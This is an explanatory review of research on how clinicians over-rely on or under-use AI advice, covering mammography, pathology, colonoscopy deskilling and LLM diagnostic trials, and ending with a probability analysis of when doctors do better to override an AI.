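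If readers in ordinary screening relied so much on the absence of AI marks that they missed many more cancers, more women would develop symptoms between screening rounds. Sánchez reports that in the large Swedish screening trial, the rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading. The AI-supported readers also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%. Readers may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not mark them, but any such losses did not outweigh the extra cancers that AI helped to find.

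### A language model with planted errors

An LLM gives its advice as a written argument, so doctors can check the reasoning, which they can't do with a bare category or mark. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors with some training in AI would catch errors in such an argument. Between June and August 2025 they enrolled 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

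Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional reference sources. For each case, the researchers also offered a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the physician could ignore. The 22 physicians in the control group were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by trained doctors.

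The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The control group averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. For the single most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, a difference of 14.4 points, or 18.3 after adjustment (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

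These two results overlap considerably. Participants earned one point for each plausible diagnosis on a list of three, one for each correct finding for or against it, and up to three for sensible next steps. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, and a reasonable alternative earned nine. A physician who picked the wrong diagnosis would therefore lose much of the reasoning score, even with otherwise respectable reasoning. It is safer to treat the results as one finding about diagnoses than as separate evidence about conclusions and reasoning.

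The average also understates the harm each error did. If the scores cover all six cases, and the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those three were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and physicians who never looked at its recommendation could not have been misled by it. Among those who did, the estimated loss rises to about 40 points, almost the same as the gap between right and wrong advice in Gaube's X-ray experiment. This rough estimate would be too high if physicians who noticed an error became suspicious and then rejected good recommendations in the other cases.

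The trial also did not measure whether the 20 hours of training helped. All the physicians had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial did show that physicians with this training still did worse when the recommendations contained mistakes. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians with similar training.

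### Whether the trial showed automation bias

One objection to calling this result automation bias is that wrong information from any source might have lowered the doctors' accuracy. If a misleading note from a colleague would have lowered it as much, the planted errors show only that the doctors were susceptible to bad advice in general.

A third group of physicians could show whether the errors depend on the advice appearing to come from an AI. They would receive the same altered recommendations, with the same freedom to ignore them, but the researchers would attribute the text to an experienced colleague. If they made fewer errors than the physicians who believed the text came from ChatGPT, the AI label would have contributed to the effect, whereas an equal number would point to an effect of advice in general.

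Gaube's experiment had this design, and its result favours the objection. Physicians followed wrong diagnoses about as often from Dr. Johnson as from CHEST-AI. But they received the advice automatically, as short written findings about X-rays, whereas Qazi's physicians had to choose to read a longer recommendation. People may be more willing to consult a machine than to bother a colleague, or more likely to believe fluent prose from one source than from the other. Gaube's experiment could not test either possibility.

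The trial also had no group that worked without recommendations, so it cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the help given by correct advice. On the assumptions used above, the unadjusted averages imply that physicians who saw the errors scored about 62% on the three altered cases, compared with 85% for the control group. If physicians working alone would have scored 75% on those cases, 13 of the 23 points would be harm from the errors, and the other ten would be help that these physicians did not receive. If they would have scored 62% alone, the errors did no harm, and the whole difference came from the good advice the control group received. A complete test would need four groups: no recommendation, a correct one, a wrong one attributed to AI, and the same wrong one attributed to a colleague.

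The objection is a good one, but it concerns the cause of the errors more than the danger to patients. The usual definition of automation bias does not require that people would resist the same advice from a person. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague only after reviewing a case themselves, whereas software can show them its conclusion first. A hospital that installs a flawed system also exposes every doctor to the same mistake, no matter how persuasive that mistake would have been from a colleague.

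The reason doctors defer to wrong advice matters for choosing a remedy. Teaching them about the failings of AI ought to help if they defer because the advice comes from a machine. But if they defer to any confident suggestion, that teaching could leave the problem unaddressed, and changing when and how the suggestion appears may be more useful.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

The imaging experiments that compared right advice with wrong advice give gaps ranging from about 14 to 60 percentage points.

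| Experiment and group | Accuracy without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | No baseline | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | No baseline | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | No baseline | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
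| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists | No baseline | About 90% | About 50% | 40 points |
| Gaube and colleagues: other physicians | No baseline | About 75% | About 38% | 38 points |
| Jabbour's study: no explanations | 73% | 75.9% | 61.7% | 14 points |
| Jabbour's study: with explanations | 73% | 77.4% | 63.9% | 14 points |

The accuracy percentages for Gaube's experiment are derived from the published gaps and the shares of physicians who caught neither, one or both of the errors. In Jabbour's study, "right" again means the standard model and "wrong" means the biased one.

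The reported drops vary partly because the studies make different comparisons. A headline drop of 60 points compares performance with correct advice to performance with wrong advice, while Jabbour's drop of 11 points compares working alone to working with wrong advice. Even a comparison with unaided work can leave some doubt if the unaided results come from different people or cases, as in the Madrid simulation.

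However, Jabbour's gap remains small when the comparison is the same as in the other experiments, probably in part because the experiments scored answers differently. A BI-RADS rating counts as correct only if the category is exactly right, so a reader who follows a wrong suggestion gets no credit. Jabbour's clinicians assessed three possible diagnoses for each patient, and a misleading prediction about one might not affect their judgment of the other two.

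The timing of the advice probably matters too. Küper's measures depend on the answers dermatologists gave before seeing the AI's suggestion, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rated mammograms with the suggestion already available. Nobody can tell from these two experiments how much of the difference comes from timing, because the doctors, images and software also differed.

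Researchers also made their systems wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in a quarter of Gaube's cases, 30% of Dratsch's main set, nearly half of Taib's and half of those given to Qazi's treatment group. This certainly raises the total number of errors, but it doesn't necessarily make a doctor more likely to follow any one wrong suggestion. It could even make that less likely, because a doctor who has just caught two mistakes has reason to look for a third. Doctors have much less reason to be on guard with a system that is wrong once in 200 cases, so high error rates in experiments are weak grounds for assuming that doctors would resist the errors they meet in a clinic.

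Building participants' trust beforehand has the opposite effect. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and Gaube's physicians read that their adviser performed as well as experts. Both setups reasonably imitate a product with a good reputation. But neither experiment included a group without that encouragement, so neither shows how much it contributed.

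In simulations, researchers also choose the AI's mistakes. A real product might never make some of them, or might make more obvious ones that doctors would catch. Gaube's team consulted six radiologists to ensure that the wrong diagnoses were plausible, and Qazi's team aimed to plant subtle errors. But real mistakes can also mislead doctors. In Taib's study, ten readers saw a commercial product's actual errors, and their sensitivity fell by 32 points on the cancers it missed.

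The effect of wrong advice also depends on how difficult the case is. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice had an especially large effect on two X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. On another X-ray, both groups did fairly well whichever advice they received. A researcher could therefore find a large or small effect in the same doctors by choosing different images.

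Volunteers in experiments may also check less carefully because they know that no patient will suffer. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes a study of clinicians treating real patients whose ECGs a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, well below the rates at which Dratsch's and Gaube's participants accepted wrong advice. But in 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

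## Why clinicians defer, and what strengthens or weakens it

A clinician who has advice from an AI tool still has to look at the case, weigh the advice against the other evidence, check anything doubtful, make a decision and learn from the patient's outcome. Automation bias can affect any of these steps. A hospital that expects its staff to discover a tool's faults by using it depends on them learning from outcomes.

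### From looking at the case to committing

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. They may never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or may look at it without taking it in. The doctor in the opening consultation could have reread "tightness on climbing stairs" in the notes and still not registered that it counts against muscular pain.

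Eye-tracking results fit this account. The breast screeners in Taib's study settled their eyes on fewer points per second with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for endoscopists, the doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. Their eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The paper also cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected AI support. Good marks make some searching unnecessary, so fewer eye movements don't prove a worse search, but they become a problem when the AI leaves an abnormality unmarked.

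Next, the doctor has to decide how much to trust the advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe a 1992 finding by John Lee and Neville Moray that people tend to side with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This would help explain why beginners are often easier to sway. Dreiseitl and Binder found in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision-support system disagreed with them. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, inexperienced readers also did worst when the suggestions were wrong. Anchoring can also have an effect here, even if the doctor hasn't decided to trust the source.

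Doctors can check advice they doubt, but checking takes effort. Researchers had long associated automation bias with multitasking. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that it also occurs when people have only one task, typically when the machine's answer is hard to verify. One look in a reference work may confirm a warning that two drugs clash. Checking a sepsis score is much harder, because the doctor has to go back through hours of measurements and may still not see how the software combined them. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students had an accurate gauge on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

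Advice can also change how sure a doctor feels when making a decision, and a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test. Fear of blame may also lead doctors to defer, if overruling the software looks harder to defend than following it.

### An experiment with pathologists

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely. An AI's estimate is therefore useful to them but hard to check.

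Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who routinely works with pathology samples. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image. The AI was a working model that the researchers had trained on breast cancer images, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

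On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without the countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 when they used the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

To count negative consultations, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and those 38 of the 560 give the 7% rate. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, experts who crossed the threshold to agree with it were wrong more often than right. Some of the 38 changes may have been small,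 since moving from 24% to 26% is enough to cross the threshold, but a laboratory that applied it strictly would still handle the sample differently.

Rosbach's group takes the match with Goddard's range of 6% to 11% as a sign that the effect is robust, but the match may be a coincidence, since the systems may have been wrong at quite different rates. Because no control group repeated the task unaided, an unknown part of the 38 may be ordinary variation between two rough estimates.

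The test for anchoring did not depend on the 25% line. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each assisted estimate from the same expert's unaided estimate and the AI's estimate, while allowing for experts who tend to guess high or low:

assisted estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The AI's coefficient was 0.44 (p < 0.001), but it should be close to zero if the AI had no influence. The AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Ignoring the constant, an expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would be expected to answer about 29%.

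This is good evidence of a pull towards the AI, but it probably overstates the pull. An expert taking a second look would tend to correct part of the first error, even with the AI's number hidden. Because the expert and the AI were assessing the same tissue, moving closer to the truth would often mean moving closer to the AI as well. The same problem affects the researchers' comparison of good and bad advice. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was nearer the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem to have given bad advice less weight but not ignored it, though a second look alone could account for some of the difference.

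Under time pressure, the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), on a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's). Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 out of 280 in each condition), but the experts' final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 points without it. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and it could easily have arisen by chance, since each condition had only 19 such cases and a spread of about 20 points.

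A ten-second timer is also a crude substitute for a long day's caseload, and earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Time pressure increased people's dependence on automation in a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, but reduced it in a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey.

More experienced pathologists relied less on AI advice. The reliance measure fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years' practice to over 15, for a total drop of 0.18. However, only two participants had practiced for under five years. Less reliance isn't always better, since experienced pathologists may also reject good advice.

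Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less (0.03 per point on a five-point confidence scale, at the edge of statistical significance), while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more (0.08 per point). Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when the AI was present. Confidence may have made the experts less critical of the AI, or agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident. The researchers recorded confidence together with each answer, so they can't tell which came first.

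### Why experience may not expose a faulty tool

The pathologists never learned whether their estimates were right. One might expect clinicians who do see results to notice when a tool is misleading them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this under conditions that made noticing much easier than it would be in a clinic.

In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

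The classification was false in both experiments because the two groups responded identically. In the first, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
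| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped produce misleading evidence. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group received a drug that worked. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would think the AI had been right. To see the mistake, the physician would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

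In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover, so a simple count did not support the classification. But most "highly sensitive" patients received the drug and most of them recovered, and people readily assume that one event causes another when both are frequent. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many physicians judged the drug by its treated patients without considering how untreated patients had done.

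Some of this behavior was more reasonable than it looks. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others, too few to rule out a real difference of 18 points, which was roughly the gap between the two ratings. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was unproven. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it might be sensible in those circumstances. The second set of ratings is harder to excuse, because the average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, which is plain evidence that people got better without the drug.

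The experiments don't show that the pattern arose because the classification came from an AI. No group saw the same classification from a human specialist, and the researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. After 60 patients for whom the AI's classifications were worthless, the physicians rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5.

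In real clinics, clinicians have more information about each patient but get much poorer feedback. Results may arrive months later or at another hospital, and the clinician's decision often determines whether there is a result at all. If the woman with chest tightness never sees a cardiologist, no test will contradict the software's low risk score. If she has a heart attack next year, a different doctor may treat her, and her own doctor may never connect it with the score.

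Clinicians learn from the errors they can see. AI systems that mark polyps during colonoscopy gave 26 or 27 false alarms per procedure in some studies. Most were brief, and a doctor can usually dismiss one by looking at the spot. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used such a system. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, mid-career doctors had learned to ignore the false ones, and most late-career doctors had stopped using the system. The sample is tiny, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. When doctor and AI both miss a polyp, however, the screen shows no sign of the error. A doctor could therefore use a tool for years, become familiar with its false alarms, and still know almost nothing about what it misses.

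### Loss of skill

Long use of AI might also make clinicians worse at working without it, a decline researchers call deskilling. If software does part of a task for months, the people who used to do that part get less practice. Unlike automation bias, which does harm while clinicians can see the AI's advice, deskilling would show when the software is off.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline at four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to mark polyps in late 2021. The AI then ran only on some days, under the rules of a separate trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients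 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the drop.

However, the drop may have had causes other than the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Budzyń's group had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The largest drops came at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

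Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. If they had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for much of the loss, because a pooled analysis of 20 trials found that AI raises the rate by about eight points. The lower rate may mean that something about the period affected every examination, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and these are the most likely to become cancer.

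Two larger studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

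| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the evidence, adjusted or unadjusted, leaves some room for a decline. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a drop of about five points. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they hardly relied on it, they are a poor test of whether reliance erodes skill. The inexperienced doctors did gain, but they were still learning, and their examinations in the first and last phases were on average about 17 months apart, long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss. Neither group's figures would show a decline in finding adenomas smaller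 than 5 millimetres.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors used to prompts might search less actively on a day without them, then recover once the prompts are removed permanently. That would be more a temporary lapse of attention than a loss of skill. But this explanation fits poorly with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which covers three years at a single centre that had AI in half its examination rooms, so examinations with and without AI again ran side by side. Detection did not decline over time in the 2,356 examinations without AI, although ordinary improvement over three years could have masked a decline.

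In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation. They argue that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their effort, for example from spotting polyps to exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In the same exchange, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

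They had also warned that existing trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study that is less open to this objection, because it compared 42 US Veterans Health Administration facilities that had AI with 97 control facilities. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection was significantly higher with the AI, so a decline among doctors who alternate is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

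Trainees, by contrast, might never acquire a skill that the software supplies. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, with better quality measures in later colonoscopies after training with AI, but they studied only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials and found that AI helps trainees while it is on. It names their performance without AI after such training as the priority for future research.

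### Fluent prose and other untested causes

Unlike polyp software, which draws a box on the screen, an LLM writes prose. This may itself make doctors defer, because confident prose that is easy to read resembles what a knowledgeable colleague might say. The evidence for this is indirect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred particularly strongly to LLM explanations that they read before forming their own judgment. In an experiment with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

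Neither result isolates the effect of fluency. An explanation adds reasons as well as style, and a doctor may defer because the reasons seem good. To separate the two, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis with the same supporting reasons, written in polished prose for one group and in clumsy notes for the other. If both groups made the same number of errors, the writing style would not explain them.

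Saved effort and a sense of shared responsibility are also hard to demonstrate as reasons for deferring. The results look the same whether a doctor accepts a wrong answer to save time or out of trust. Recording which parts of the patient's file each doctor opened would help distinguish those who never looked at the contrary evidence from those who read it and gave it too little weight.

Complacency about a very reliable system may be the hardest cause to test, because the errors have to be rare. If the software is wrong once in 200 cases, each doctor would have to read about 4,000 cases for a researcher to observe their responses to 20 errors.

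## Ignoring good advice, and when deferring is the better choice

Clinicians also reject correct advice, as the dermatologists in Küper's study usually did when the AI could have corrected them. This error, called under-reliance, becomes more harmful as systems improve, because a more accurate system gives clinicians more good advice to reject.

One proposed cause is algorithm aversion, which is distrust of an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than a person's. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. But a doctor who keeps a wrong answer may just be overconfident, and might have ignored a colleague too. Disliking the source also doesn't always change what doctors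 do, as Gaube's radiologists showed.

### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

The most detailed measurements of under-reliance come from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had seen only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

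The AI's predictions matched the specialists' assessments better than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

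To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same evidence. They used this equation, in which odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it)

An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own assessment (*d* = 1). The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, close to ideal, but their *b* was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI then provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The ideal reasoner would move to 69%, but a radiologist with the average weights would move to about 34%. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect,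 the reverse of automation bias.

Giving good evidence too little weight limits its benefit but shouldn't make anyone less accurate, because even a small step in the right direction helps. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The radiologist and the AI used the same X-ray, so the prediction partly repeated what the radiologist had already seen, and a faint shadow that slightly raised both their estimates was counted twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists tended to raise their estimates, whereas the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

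Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would do best to send some cases to the AI alone and others to a radiologist alone, and would rarely gain from using both on the same case. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, in which the AI would read the cases it could classify with high confidence and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its prediction only when they were unsure.

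These conclusions depend on how radiologists used one image-reading model from 2019. If they had combined its predictions with their own judgment correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist using AI. The results also don't mean that doctors in general underweight AI, since Dratsch's radiologists followed most of the wrong categories the software suggested. That software proposed a single answer, while Agarwal's AI gave a list of probabilities, and a list may be easier to discount.

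### Doctors working with language models

The best-known example of wasted advice from an LLM is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran in late 2023 and published in 2024. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and the other had only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

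The physicians had access to a system that outscored them, yet they barely improved. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure why. Suggested reasons include anchoring on a first diagnosis and dismissing correct suggestions, which would be under-reliance. Another is poor prompting, since a physician who asked GPT-4 the wrong question may never have received the good advice.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have found better results when clinicians work with AI. Goh's group later tested 92 physicians on treatment and other management decisions. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI made separate diagnoses, and the AI then summarized where they agreed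 and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an LLM tool that cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right 87.5% of the time.

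The table also includes a 2025 diagnostic study by McDuff and colleagues. The figures for that study and the scores for Goh's management trial come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026).

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh's later trial: management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues: diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
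| *From Tool to Teammate*: diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

AI alone has the highest score in every row, but its lead was under one point in the management trial and was not statistically significant in *From Tool to Teammate*. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports one exception to the pattern. Students using ChatGPT-4o made the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it, and they also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. That trial used only three cases, so one case that suited the students could have changed the comparison.

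Reviews support the general pattern but cannot show how large it is for doctors using LLMs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

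*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review limited to LLMs, could pool only two studies of diagnostic and management scores. The average gain over clinicians alone was 4.9 points, but the predicted range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

### When overriding pays

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's chest pain is angina. Exactly one of them must be right. Let *q* be the doctor's accuracy and *p* the AI's, and assume for now that their errors are independent. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in a share *q*(1 − *p*) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share *p*(1 − *q*). When they disagree, the chance that the doctor is right is therefore

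*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If the doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The doctor will be right in eight of these and the AI in 18, so the doctor's chance of being right when they disagree is 8 ÷ 26, or about 31%. This chance is above one half only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI. Still, a doctor who could pick out those eight cases and defer in the other 18 would raise the final accuracy from 90% to 98%.

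The formula averages over both kinds of disagreement. If 20% of such patients have angina, and the doctor and the AI are each as accurate for patients with it as for those without it, a doctor who says "angina" when the AI says "no" has a 10% chance of being right.

Overriding the AI can be the better choice when the doctor has information the AI lacks. In the main example, the odds that the doctor is right are 8 to 18, or 4 to 9. Suppose the doctor presses on the patient's chest and finds no tenderness, which counts against muscular pain, and the AI has no record of this. If that finding is three times as likely when the doctor's diagnosis is right as when the AI's is, the odds become 12 to 9, and the doctor's chance of being right rises to 57%. Any new finding more than 2.25 times as likely when the doctor is right would make overriding the better bet.

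The finding has to be new, however. If the doctor reached 80% accuracy by examining patients in this way, that figure already reflects the examination, and counting it again would repeat the mistake of Agarwal's radiologists. The clinical history did give those radiologists useful information that the AI lacked, and it improved their estimates. When an LLM reads the whole record, the doctor has a smaller advantage, limited to information nobody has written down.

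Correlated errors also affect the result, in a direction that may be surprising. The table shows how the result changes with how often both are wrong, with the accuracies held at 80% and 90%.

| Both wrong, per 100 cases | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right | Doctor's chance when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 22% |
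| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

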